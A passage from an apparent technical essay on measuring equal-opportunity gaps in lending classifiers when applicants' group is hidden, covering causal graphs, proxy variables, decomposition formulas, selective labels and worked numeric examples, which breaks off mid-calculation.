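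Using a proxy as an input causes another problem when the file contains only approved loans. Postcode and income both affect Ŷ, so Ŷ is a collider, and selecting on approval can make the two related among approved applicants even if they were unrelated in the applicant pool.

**A proxy that affects the true outcome.** Suppose the lender ignores addresses, but living near jobs helps people repay. Among all applicants in a group, address and approval are independent. But equal opportunity concerns only people who would repay, and selecting them opens the path Z → Y ← W → Ŷ.

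For example, suppose that half of a group's applicants live in a district with plenty of jobs, half have high incomes, and the two are unrelated. Applicants repay if they have either advantage, and the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. It therefore approves 50% of applicants in each district. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 50% in the district with plenty of jobs but 100% in the district with fewer jobs, where only people with high incomes repay. If group 1 mostly lives in the district with fewer jobs, an auditor who treated address only as a sign of group membership would conclude that the lender favours group 1.

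Conditioning on Y=1 can also create a dependence between two proxies, even when neither affects repayment. First names go in and out of fashion, so a first name reflects age as well as group, and an address may reflect income as well as group. Suppose the earlier example, in which people repay if they are over forty or have a high income, holds within one group. Suppose also that the people with old-fashioned names are exactly those over forty, and the people living in expensive districts are exactly those with a high income. Among all applicants in the group, name and address are unrelated. Among would-be repayers, half of those with old-fashioned names live in expensive districts, compared with all of those with modern names. A method that assumes the two proxies are independent within each group would go wrong here. Conditioning on age or income as well would block the path between name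 and address.

Two proxies, such as surname and address, can remain dependent given the census category if both reflect a finer category, such as national origin. The census category "Asian", for example, combines national origins whose surnames, homes and incomes differ. Suppose a category contains two national origins in equal numbers. In the first, 90% of people have a surname from a certain list and 80% live in the north of the city. In the second, the figures are 10% and 20%. Even if surname and address are independent within each national origin, 74% of people with a listed surname live in the north (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%), compared with 50% of the whole category.

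National origin can also connect a proxy to the decision. McCartan and colleagues point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to have a high income. If the lender favors applicants with higher incomes, surname will predict approval among Asian Americans. McCartan and colleagues still expect conditioning on race to remove much of the association between surname and outcome, so the question is often how large the remaining bias is.

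### What the auditor knows about the classifier

The arrows into Ŷ are different from the rest, because an auditor with access to the classifier can look them up. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) draw the classifier's output as a node with no arrows leaving it, whose only causes are its inputs. Write X for all of those inputs together, and f(x) for the chance that the classifier approves an applicant with inputs x. If the classifier is blind, then

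P(Ŷ=1 | X=x, A=a, Y=y) = f(x).

Given the classifier's inputs X, the decision is independent of group and true outcome. This follows from how the classifier works and requires no assumption about society, but it holds only if X includes every input. It fails if the lender also uses a purchased credit score that the auditor can't see and that is related to group, or if a loan officer can override the model.

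The true positive rate of each group is then

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a) = Σₓ f(x) · P(X=x | Y=1, A=a).

The auditor knows f(x), so she only needs the distribution of inputs among the people in each group who would repay a loan if given one. Estimating that distribution still requires information about group membership, even though the classifier does not take it as an input.

Y may still depend on A given the inputs, because group can affect repayment through things the lender never records, such as savings or relatives who can help in a bad month. Suppose that 100 applicants have the same income, age and postcode, and that 50 belong to each group. Thirty members of group 0 and twenty of group 1 would repay. An auditor who knows that the applicants are evenly split, but treats Y as independent of A given the inputs, might assign 25 of the 50 would-be repayers to each group, when the correct numbers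 are 30 and 20. Race probabilities that are accurate for applicants in general can therefore be wrong for those who would repay, who are the people equal opportunity concerns.

### Intervening on the proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues recommend separating the attribute from its proxies for another reason. An intervention on race is hard to define, but the name or postcode on an application is easy to change. They use "proxy" more narrowly than we do, to mean a variable that the attribute affects and that the auditor judges should not influence the prediction.

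Write do(Z=z) for setting the proxy to z for everyone. A classifier shows no proxy discrimination if

P(Ŷ=1 | do(Z=z)) = P(Ŷ=1 | do(Z=z′))

for every pair of values z and z′. If the proxy does not affect any of the other inputs, leaving it out of the classifier is enough to satisfy this condition.

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a classifier that does use the proxy. Because changing the proxy leaves the other inputs as they were, the auditor can run the classifier on every application with the proxy set to z and average the results:

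P(Ŷ=1 | do(Z=z)) = average of f(z, xᵢ) over all applicants i,

where xᵢ stands for applicant i's other inputs. Suppose a lender requires an income of $50,000 in one district and $45,000 everywhere else. If 52% of applicants earn at least $50,000 and 60% earn at least $45,000, the lender would approve 52% if everyone lived in that district and 60% if nobody did. The difference of 8 points is proxy discrimination, and the auditor can measure it without knowing anyone's race.

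The calculation is harder if the proxy affects other inputs. Suppose that living in the district lowers income by $5,000 because there are fewer jobs, and that belonging to group 1 lowers it by another $10,000. Dropping the postcode would not remove the district's influence, because income reflects it. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, when all the effects are linear, the classifier has to use the postcode to cancel that influence. In this example, it would add $5,000 to the income of everyone in the district.

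The hidden attribute makes the district's $5,000 effect harder to estimate. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the district. Average income is then $11,000 lower inside the district than outside, and $6,000 of that gap arises because more of the district's residents belong to group 1. An auditor with a record of group could compare residents and non-residents within each group and find the $5,000 effect. Without that record, she might attribute the whole $11,000 to the district.

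Even in the simple case, resetting the proxy measures how strongly the lender responds to postcodes, averaged over all applicants, whereas equal opportunity concerns only those who would repay. How much that response contributes to a gap between groups depends on where each group lives. Suppose incomes have the same distribution in both groups and in every district. If 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the district, the 8-point response produces a gap in approval rates of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points. If both groups are equally likely to live there, it produces no gap. A lender that ignores postcodes could pass the test and still have a 20-point gap because the groups' incomes differ.

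Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a stricter view, in which any effect of group on the decision is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a variable whose influence the auditor accepts as legitimate. When the true outcome is the only resolving variable, they call this standard a causal analogue of equalized odds. In the lender's graph no arrow leaves Y, so no path from group to decision can pass through it. The lender would therefore fail this standard if group affected any input, even if both groups had identical error rates.

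### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to drawing race or sex as a node with arrows leading to its effects. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories violate this assumption because many of their supposed effects are part of what the categories are.

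In one of their examples, a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". If the graph is modular, we could have all Catholics attend Saturday services at a temple instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. But Mass is partly constitutive of Catholicism, meaning it helps make Catholicism what it is. National origin and census category are related in the same way, because a Korean applicant counts as Asian by definition, not because being Korean causes being Asian.

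Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. A causal analyst would typically treat department as a mediator and ask how women would fare if department choice were held fixed. They respond that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex. If men and women applied to mathematics equally often, sex would mean something different, and it is unclear what we could learn about discrimination in our world from admissions in that one.

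They also argue that discrimination is distinctively wrong because of these social meanings. Someone who rejects applicants with attached earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but earlobes don't affect people's standing in society. If we strip sex or race of its connections to work, income and neighbourhood, we also remove the reason to care so much about its direct effect.

One reply is that experiments on discrimination don't need to change anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that such studies manipulate a signal of race. Changing the name is informative because employers treat it as evidence of the applicant's race. Resetting a name in a classifier's input is a similar experiment.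 But we can't learn how race affected the applicant's income years earlier by changing a signal at the moment of decision, and we need to know that effect for the indirect error rate.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think Weinberger's reply concedes too much, because keeping race separate from its signals requires treating schooling, social class and much else as signals, which leaves race as little more than appearance and ancestry. They propose using two causal models at different levels of detail. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because the object was red, but we wouldn't put both in one graph as separate causes. Similarly, they put race in one model and its constituents, such as ancestry, names and schooling, in another. Changing someone's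 race then means changing enough of the constituents to change their racial category, and modularity only has to hold within each model.

This makes interventions on race coherent, but there may be many of them. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues accept that choosing among such changes, or averaging them, is partly a moral decision. Courts face the same choice. When the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man fired for being gay, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would have fired.

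Other replies keep race in the graph but reinterpret the intervention. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, treats it as an idealisation that gives information about the effects of things people can change, which makes it testable. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the modularity assumption by using backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace membership of the other group back to different starting conditions. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) summarises the work of VanderWeele and Robinson, who would ask about factors that a policy could change, such as education or socioeconomic status. For the lender, this could mean asking how much the gap would shrink if both groups had the same incomes. The answer would help in deciding what to do about the gap, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt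 that it can show whether the current practice is discriminatory.

The objection is more serious for some of an auditor's measures than for others. The equal opportunity gap compares actual groups, so it does not require an intervention on race. If a classifier has a race column, changing the entry in that column is also well defined, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would deny that this captures everything we mean by racial discrimination. The objection is most serious for dividing a gap into indirect and spurious parts, because the division depends on what would have been different about an applicant in the other group. If a lender's classifier does not use race, the whole gap consists of these two parts.

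The division can still be useful, but an auditor who reports it has to say which features she counts as part of race, which she counts as effects of race, and why. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but argues that each test needs a sociological theory of what race is and a normative theory of fair treatment.

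### When the graph is uncertain

Even people who accept interventions on race may disagree about which arrows to draw in the graph. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs with ten variables, and data alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) measure how much the choice of graph affects an audit of counterfactual fairness.

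Their method resamples the training data, usually 100 times, and uses an algorithm to search each sample for graphs that fit. The auditor can impose restrictions, for example that nothing in the data causes race. The method keeps every graph that the algorithm cannot distinguish from the best one. For each graph, it fits causal equations and computes what each person's features would have been in the other group. It then counts how many of the classifier's predictions change and reports the range across graphs.

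A simulation with one protected attribute and two features estimated how many negative predictions would become positive if the attribute changed from 0 to 1. The results for a logistic regression classifier depended heavily on the restrictions.

| Restriction on the graphs | Average share that switches | 95% interval across graphs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| The features cannot cause the attribute | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
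| The attribute cannot directly cause the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

The last two intervals are fairly narrow and don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. A narrow interval means that the graphs allowed by the restrictions give similar estimates, but the restrictions may be mistaken.

Valério and colleagues also audited classifiers trained on COMPAS data without race as an input. They required race, age and sex to come before the other variables in the causal graph, with no arrows among the three. For one classifier, changing white defendants' race to Black switched 28.8% of the predictions that they would not reoffend, with an interval from 28.8% to 28.8%. This interval is implausibly narrow. It covers uncertainty about the graph given the restrictions, but not the possibility of hidden common causes, which the method assumes away.

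That assumption prevents us from applying the method directly to the lender, whose most important variable is hidden, because the search algorithm can't find arrows from a variable that isn't in the data. The method also counts changed predictions among all applicants, whereas equal opportunity concerns only those who would repay. And the algorithm assumes faithfulness, which means that any independence between variables comes from missing arrows, not from effects that cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues note that designed predictors can easily violate this, since a developer may tune a classifier to make effects cancel. An auditor should therefore take the arrows into Ŷ from the classifier itself.

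A more practical approach is for the lender to draw a few graphs that differ in the disputed arrows and calculate the measure under each. As a complementary approach, Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, measures how unfair a classifier could become as hidden confounding departs from the assumed model within stated limits.

The arrows around the proxies deserve the most attention. If the lender had recorded group and true outcome, a mistake about whether group affects income would distort the gap's direct, indirect and spurious parts but not its total. When group is hidden, the auditor estimates the total through proxies, so a missing arrow from postcode to repayment can make the total wrong.

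## What could be estimated if the attribute were recorded

Suppose the lender had recorded every applicant's group, and the auditor also knew who would repay. She could calculate the 20-point gap by subtraction, but she might still not know how much of it comes through income and how much through age. A proxy for group would not help, because she would already know each applicant's group. Missing repayment records cause a separate problem unrelated to group.

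### The explanation criterion

The indirect part of the gap depends on what would-be repayers in group 0 would have earned in group 1, which nobody has observed. Zhang and Bareinboim give a condition, the explanation criterion, under which the incomes of would-be repayers of the same age who are actually in group 1 are a valid substitute.

The criterion divides the classifier's inputs, other than group, into those affected by neither group nor the true outcome, such as age, and those affected by at least one of them, such as income. A set of recorded variables is an "explaining set" if it meets three conditions.

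1. It includes every input of the same kind as age. These inputs keep their actual values when we imagine a change of group, so we have to know them to work out the decision.
2. It includes no variable on a causal path from group or true outcome to an input such as income, and no effect of such a variable. Adjusting for income, or for savings that depend on income, would hold fixed part of the difference we want to measure.
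3. It blocks every non-causal path from group or true outcome to inputs such as income. If group and age share a cause and age affects income, for example, the set has to include age.

The third condition fails in the COMPAS graph when the classifier uses prior convictions. Prior convictions (W) affect reoffending (Y), so the graph has an arrow from W to Y. Followed backwards, this arrow is a non-causal path from the true outcome to an input of the classifier. This path has no intermediate variable to condition on, and the second condition rules out conditioning on prior convictions, so no explaining set exists. If the classifier uses only race and background, the last two conditions exclude nothing, and the background variables are an explaining set.

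The lender's graph has the same problem, because income affects repayment. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure doesn't prove that estimation is impossible, but a small example does. Suppose all applicants are the same age, 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have high incomes, and group and income share no cause. People repay exactly when they have a high income, and the lender approves exactly those people. Everyone who would repay, in either group, has a high income, so substituting one group's incomes for the other's changes nothing, and the estimated indirect part is zero.

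The true indirect part is large. If belonging to group 1 never raises anyone's income, 50 of every 80 people with high incomes in group 0 would still have had high incomes in group 1. The approval rate of would-be repayers in group 0 would then fall from 100% to 62.5%, so the indirect part would be −37.5 points. But the 20% of group 0 with low incomes might all have had high incomes in group 1. In that case, only 30 of the 80 would have kept theirs, the rate would fall to 37.5%, and the indirect part would be −62.5 points. The lender's records would be identical in both cases. The spurious part exactly offsets the indirect part in each, since the total gap is zero.

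An auditor could choose between these cases if she knew the equations that determine income, but she can't learn them from the records alone.

### Formulas for the three parts

When an explaining set exists, one general formula gives all three parts. Write R(a, a′, a″) for the approval rate that would-be repayers in group a″ would have if the lender saw them as group a and their mediators were what they would have been in group a′. Then

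R(a, a′, a″) = Σ f(a, w, c) · P(w | A=a′, c, Y=1) · P(c | A=a″, Y=1),

where the sum runs over all values w of the mediators and c of the explaining set, and f(a, w, c) is the classifier's chance of approving someone with those inputs.

To derive this, we split the would-be repayers in group a″ by age, which gives the last factor. The criterion guarantees that among people of the same age, the mediator they would have had in group a′ is unrelated to their actual group and outcome. We can therefore use the mediators of would-be repayers of the same age who are actually in group a′, which gives the middle factor. Running the classifier on the result gives f.

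Substituting this into the definitions of the three parts gives

DE(0→1) = R(1,0,0) − R(0,0,0) = Σ [f(1,w,c) − f(0,w,c)] · P(w | A=0, c, Y=1) · P(c | A=0, Y=1)

IE(0→1) = R(0,1,0) − R(0,0,0) = Σ f(0,w,c) · [P(w | A=1, c, Y=1) − P(w | A=0, c, Y=1)] · P(c | A=0, Y=1)

SE(0→1) = R(0,0,1) − R(0,0,0) = Σ f(0,w,c) · P(w | A=0, c, Y=1) · [P(c | A=1, Y=1) − P(c | A=0, Y=1)].

The conference paper's formulas for the indirect and spurious parts do not match the definitions. The indirect formula has f(1,w,c) where the definition gives f(0,w,c), and the spurious formula has group 1 in both of the first two factors. The main text of the technical report repeats both formulas, although Zhang and Bareinboim prove the correct general formula in its appendix. For group 0, the printed formulas equal −IE(1→0) and −SE(1→0), not the quantities on the left of the equations. They still add up correctly with the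 direct part because the decomposition of the gap requires these terms. The error can be as large as 100 points. For the lender that refuses only people who are both in group 1 and on a low income, IE(0→1) is zero by definition, but the printed formula gives −100 points.

We can reproduce the earlier 80–75–65–60 breakdown if we replace income with a mediator that does not affect repayment. Suppose the lender favours people who apply at a branch, and group 1 lives in neighbourhoods with fewer branches. The approval rate starts at 50%, rises by 20 percentage points for applicants who apply at a branch and by 25 for those over forty, and falls by 5 for those in group 1.

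| Applicants who would repay | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 600 | 400 |
| Over forty | 360 (60%) | 160 (40%) |
| Applied at a branch, in either age group | 75% | 25% |

For group 0 as it is, R(0,0,0) = 50 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.6 × 25 = 80%. Changing the label subtracts 5 points, so R(1,0,0) = 75%. Using group 1's branch rate subtracts another 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, so R(1,1,0) = 65%. Using group 1's ages subtracts 0.2 × 25 = 5 points, so R(1,1,1) = 60%, which is group 1's actual rate.

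The criterion would also fail here if income affected whether people apply at a branch. Income would then link branch to repayment, and the auditor could not adjust for it because it would also lie on a causal path from group to branch.

### The direct part needs less

The direct part does not need the criterion when we measure it on people whose mediators we leave alone. DE(0→1) concerns members of group 0 who keep the incomes they actually have. The auditor can take every would-be repayer in group 0, change the label to group 1, run the classifier again and average the change in approval:

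DE(0→1) = average of f(1, Wᵢ, Cᵢ) − f(0, Wᵢ, Cᵢ) over would-be repayers i in group 0.

This works even if income affects repayment or shares hidden causes with it. Subtracting the direct part from the total gap gives the combined indirect and spurious parts. The explanation criterion is therefore needed only to separate those two parts, or to measure a direct part at incomes that people did not have. For a blind lender, whose direct part is zero, the criterion is needed for the whole breakdown.

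### The weighted estimator

With many inputs, summing over every combination of values becomes impractical, because most combinations occur rarely or never in the data. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore propose an estimator that uses inverse probability weighting. It replaces the sum with an average over the n applicants:

If the attribute A were recorded, the estimator could be computed directly as R̂(a, a′, a″) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(a, Wᵢ, Cᵢ) · 1[Aᵢ=a′, Yᵢ=1] · P̂(a″ | Cᵢ, Y=1) / [P̂(a′ | Cᵢ, Y=1) · P̂(a″, Y=1)]. This averages f(a, W, C) over individuals with A = a′ and Y = 1, weighted to match the distribution of C among those with A = a″ and Y = 1.

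The indicator 1[…] equals 1 for people in group a′ who would repay and 0 for everyone else. The remaining factors weight these people so that their age distribution matches that of group a″.

In the branch example, R(1,1,0) uses the would-be repayers in group 1, weighted to match group 0's age distribution. Group 0 has 360 people over forty and group 1 has 160, so each of the 160 counts 2.25 times. Both groups have 240 younger people, so each younger person in group 1 counts once. The lender approves 75% of the older people in group 1 and 50% of the younger ones, so the weighted rate is (360 × 75% + 240 × 50%) / 600 = 65%, as before.

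The technical report's estimator for the indirect part appears to have its two denominators swapped. In the branch example, the printed formula gives about −104 points instead of −10, but a difference between two rates can't be below −100 points. Taking the difference of two R̂ terms avoids the error.

The estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the sample grows, if the model for the probability of group membership given age is correct. Consistency also requires members of both groups at every age. The estimator can't be used in the extreme COMPAS example, where race and background always coincide, because there is nobody to reweight.

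The group attribute enters these formulas in six places.

| Term | Meaning | Available without group data? |
|---|---|---|
| f(a, w, c) | The classifier's chance of approval with the label set to a | Yes, from the classifier |
| P(w \| A=a′, c, Y=1) | Mediators of would-be repayers in group a′ at a given age | No |
| P(c \| A=a″, Y=1) | Ages of would-be repayers in group a″ | No |
| 1[Aᵢ=a′] | Whether applicant i belongs to group a′ | No |
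| P(a \| Cᵢ, Y=1) | Chance that a would-be repayer of that age belongs to group a | No |
| P(a, Y=1) | Share of applicants who belong to group a and would repay | No |

When group membership is hidden, the last five have to be estimated from proxies. One function would be enough for all of them, P(A=1 | w, c, Y=1), which is the probability that a would-be repayer with given inputs belongs to group 1. The auditor doesn't need to know each person's group, because replacing the group indicator with this probability does not change the expected value of the average. BISG does not provide this probability without further assumptions, because it does not use income, age or repayment.

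### The COMPAS experiment

Zhang and Bareinboim tried the method on data that the news organisation ProPublica published about people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The data cover more than 11,000 people, but the study kept only the Black and white defendants. The researchers trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending and measured gaps in false positive rates.

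A classifier that used race, background and prior convictions was 74.6% accurate, with a gap of −0.077. A second classifier, which used the same inputs but had to keep the gap within 0.01 of zero, was 73.7% accurate, with a gap of −0.005. The explanation criterion fails for both, so Zhang and Bareinboim could not use their formulas to estimate any of the gap's three parts. They warned that the second classifier might still discriminate directly, as a similar one had in their simulation.

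They then removed prior convictions from the inputs. Without a fairness constraint, the restricted classifier had a direct part of −0.066. Constraining the total gap reversed the sign of the direct part and shrank it to 0.015, still outside the 0.01 tolerance. Constraining the direct part itself brought it to −0.001, with an accuracy of 72.1%.

The signs of the gaps are puzzling. Zhang and Bareinboim code Black defendants as group 1, so a negative gap means that the classifier wrongly flagged Black defendants less often than white defendants. ProPublica found the reverse for COMPAS itself. The results are therefore better evidence about how the constraints behave than about discrimination in COMPAS.

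The direct parts omitted for the first two classifiers could have been estimated. Zhang and Bareinboim define the direct part on white defendants who would not reoffend, with their prior convictions unchanged. Changing the race label for those defendants and rerunning each classifier would have given the estimate. For defendants in group 0, the weights in the estimator cancel and leave exactly this calculation. Only the division between the indirect and spurious parts could not be estimated.

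Dropping an input is also a remedy only for a developer, because an auditor has to assess the lender's actual classifier. A classifier that ignores prior convictions and every other effect of race has no indirect part, so its breakdown doesn't show the indirect part of the classifier that used them.

### When only approved applicants show whether they repay

All of these formulas condition on Y=1, but a lender sees repayment only on the loans it made. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the running example, the lender's file would contain the first three rows of this table but not the fourth.

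| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 240 | 480 |
| Approved and defaulted | 120 | 60 |
| Refused | 240 | 360 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 160 | 120 |

An auditor can't solve the problem by leaving out refused applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal opportunity gap among accepted applicants is always zero, because the lender approved all of them.

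Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists reweighting and extrapolation among the usual techniques. The simplest version assumes that refused applicants in each group would have repaid as often as approved ones. This is true in group 1, where both rates are two-thirds, so the estimated true positive rate is correct at 60%. In group 0, 89% of approved applicants repaid but only a third of refused applicants would have. The auditor would count 320 would-be repayers among the refused instead of 120, and estimate the true positive rate as 480 / 800 = 60% instead of 80%. The 20-point gap between the groups would disappear because the lender is better at picking out repayers in group 0.

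Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for this distortion. Filling in outcomes multiplies a group's true positive rate by

1 − r · e / s,

where r is the group's refusal rate, e is how much the filled-in outcomes overstate repayment among refused applicants, and s is the share of the group that then counts as would-be repayers. For group 0, this is 1 − 0.40 × 0.56 / 0.89 = 0.75, which turns 80% into 60%.

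The auditor can do better if she knows more about the applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and recover it exactly under two assumptions. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among applicants with the same recorded features, the approved and the refused would repay equally often. The second is strict overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The same assumptions are enough to recover the equal opportunity gap, provided that the features include group or that group adds no information beyond them.

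These assumptions tend to conflict in lending. If a known classifier makes every decision, outcomes are missing at random given its inputs, because nothing else affects approval. But a classifier with a fixed cut-off never approves anyone below it, so overlap fails. A loan officer may approve some applicants of every kind, but probably also responds to things the file doesn't record, such as how the applicant explained a missed payment. Applicants can also turn down an offer, and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

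If both assumptions hold, the auditor can replace the indicator for Y=1 in the weighted estimator with the probability of repayment given group and inputs, estimated from approved applicants. When group is hidden, the auditor has to estimate this probability using proxies too.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) uses weaker assumptions, which let refused applicants differ from approved ones with the same features, within limits the researcher sets. One option is to assume that the default rate of refused applicants would be at most a chosen multiple of the rate for approved applicants with the same features. The table shows what this would imply for the lender, using group as the only feature.

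| Assumption about refused applicants | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | Group 1 minus group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their true outcomes are known | 60% | 80% | −20 points |
| They default as often as approved applicants | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| They default one to two times as often | 60% to 75% | 60% to 63% | −3 to +15 |
| They default one to six times as often | 60% to 100% | 60% to 80% | −20 to +40 |
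| None | 50% to 100% | 57% to 100% | −50 to +43 |

Doubling the default rate gives a range that misses the true gap, because refused applicants in group 0 would default six times as often as approved ones. Features such as income should explain some of that difference and make smaller multiples more plausible.

The auditor can also use an outcome that is visible for everyone, such as default on a credit card, as a proxy for default on the loan. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the two outcomes match equally often among approved and refused applicants. Suppose they match for 90% of approved applicants, and 30% of refused applicants defaulted on a card. Then between 20% and 40% of refused applicants would have defaulted on the loan.

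**Lenient decision-makers.** The true positive rate of the lender's own decisions is P(Ŷ=1, Y=1 | A=a) / P(Y=1 | A=a). The lender's file contains the numerator, which is 40% for group 1 and 53% for group 0. The only missing number for each group is the denominator, the share who would repay, which is two-thirds for both groups in the example.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates the equivalent number for bail decisions in New York City, using 595,186 cases assigned roughly at random to 268 judges. A judge who released every defendant would reveal the misconduct rate of all defendants, so the paper extrapolates from lenient judges to that case. It estimates that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would fail to appear or be rearrested if released. It then evaluates an algorithm that does not use race. The algorithm recommended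 release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A calculation using only released defendants gave a figure 1.2 points lower, so selective labels introduced little bias in this case. Equal opportunity concerns the defendants who would not have misbehaved, and among them the disparity was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

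A lender could use this method if it assigned applications at random to loan officers who differ in strictness, and if some officers approved nearly everyone. The second requirement seems hard to meet, because lenders have a strong reason not to employ such officers.

### Proxies for hidden outcomes

*Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (Guo, Ghassami and colleagues, 2026) extends proxy methods from hidden attributes to outcomes that are never observed for anyone, using three observed proxies for the outcome. The paper doesn't discuss fairness, but an auditor might use missed rent, unpaid utility bills and credit card default as proxies for whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

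The method requires the three proxies to be independent of one another among people with the same true outcome, treatment and background variables. For a yes-or-no outcome, each proxy must also be related to the outcome, and the researcher must know the direction of at least one of these relationships. Under these conditions, the observed data determine the joint distribution of the true outcome and all the other variables, even if all three proxies are biased.

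Guo and colleagues then build an estimator. For a yes-or-no outcome, they rescale each proxy to average 1 among people with the outcome and 0 among people without it. Calling the rescaled proxies h₁, h₂ and h₃, they replace the missing outcome with

h₁h₂ + h₁h₃ + h₂h₃ − 2h₁h₂h₃.

If each h were exactly 0 or 1, this would be a majority vote. It still has the right average when the model for one of the three proxies is wrong.

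In simulations with only yes-or-no variables, using a single proxy in place of the outcome underestimated an effect of 0.59 by about 0.12, while the new estimator was off by 0.002 or less. Its variance was nearly three times that of an estimator that used the true outcome. With continuous proxies and background variables, its variance was about thirty times as large at sample sizes of 500 and 1,000, and much larger still at 200.

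For the lender, the main benefit would be that the auditor could study refused applicants separately, without assuming that they resemble approved applicants or that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. Rambachan and colleagues obtain only a range with one proxy outcome, but three proxies could give a single value.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the proxies are independent among people with the same repayment outcome. A job loss could make someone miss rent, utility and card payments in the same month, so the proxies would be related even among people who would eventually have repaid the loan. The method might also recover a hidden category such as "short of money this year" instead of "would repay this loan". An auditor could partly check for this by applying the method to approved applicants and comparing the results with their actual repayments.

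The method also assumes the other variables are recorded. If group membership is also hidden, the proxies have to distinguish four kinds of people (would-be repayers and would-be defaulters in each group) instead of two.

### What is identified when group is known

The table assumes that the auditor has every applicant's group and inputs and can run the classifier. For the first five rows, she also knows who would repay. The direct part is DE(0→1), measured on group 0.

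| Graph or data | Total gap | Direct part | Indirect and spurious parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses group and income, and income affects repayment | Identified | Identified | Only their sum |
| The classifier uses income but not group, and income affects repayment | Identified | Zero | Only their sum, which is the whole gap |
| The classifier uses only group and age | Identified | Identified | Both identified; the indirect part is zero |
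| The classifier uses group, age and branch, and age blocks every non-causal path to branch | Identified | Identified | Both identified |
| As in the previous row, but a hidden cause links branch to group or repayment | Identified | Identified | In general, only their sum |
| Repayment seen only for approved applicants, with no further assumptions | Only a range | Only a range, or zero if the classifier is blind | Not identified |
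| Repayment seen only for approved applicants, missing at random, with strict overlap | Identified | Identified | As in the row above that matches the graph |

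## Using a predicted attribute in place of the true one

An auditor whose data doesn't record group membership can predict it and calculate the gap from the predictions, using either thresholding or weighting. Thresholding assigns a person to a group when her predicted probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 50% or 80%, and leaves her out if neither probability does. Weighting counts each person partly in each group, so someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group 1 counts as 0.7 of a member of group 1 and 0.3 of a member of group 0. Auditors can use either method with BISG probabilities. Both methods usually give the wrong gap, even when the predictions are good and the sample is very large.

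### The lending example without the group column

We return to the 1,000 applicants who would repay, and assume that the auditor knows who they are but not which group each belongs to. She has two proxies for group. The first, S, is a surrogate, which is an attempt to measure group itself that is known to be more accurate than random guessing. In this example, S is a reviewer's guess at each applicant's group. The second, Z, is a weaker sign of group, such as a first name that is more common in group 1.

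| Applicants who would repay | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 400 | 600 |
| Approved | 60% | 80% |
| S = 1 | 80% | 10% |
| Z = 1 | 70% | 20% |

We also assume that S, Z and approval are independent within each group of would-be repayers. This assumption makes the auditor's task easier, but real proxies often violate it.

Suppose she treats the label S as if it were the true group.

| | Really in group 1 | Really in group 0 | Approved |
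|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 320 | 60 | 240 of 380 (63.2%) |
| S = 0 | 80 | 540 | 480 of 620 (77.4%) |

The measured gap is 14.3 points instead of 20. The 60 mislabeled members of group 0 raise the approval rate where S=1, and the 80 mislabeled members of group 1 lower it where S=0.

To use weighting, she needs the probability of belonging to group 1 given the label, among people who would repay. P(A=1 | S=1, Y=1) is 320/380, or 84.2%, and P(A=1 | S=0, Y=1) is 80/620, or 12.9%. Her estimate of group 1's approval rate is then

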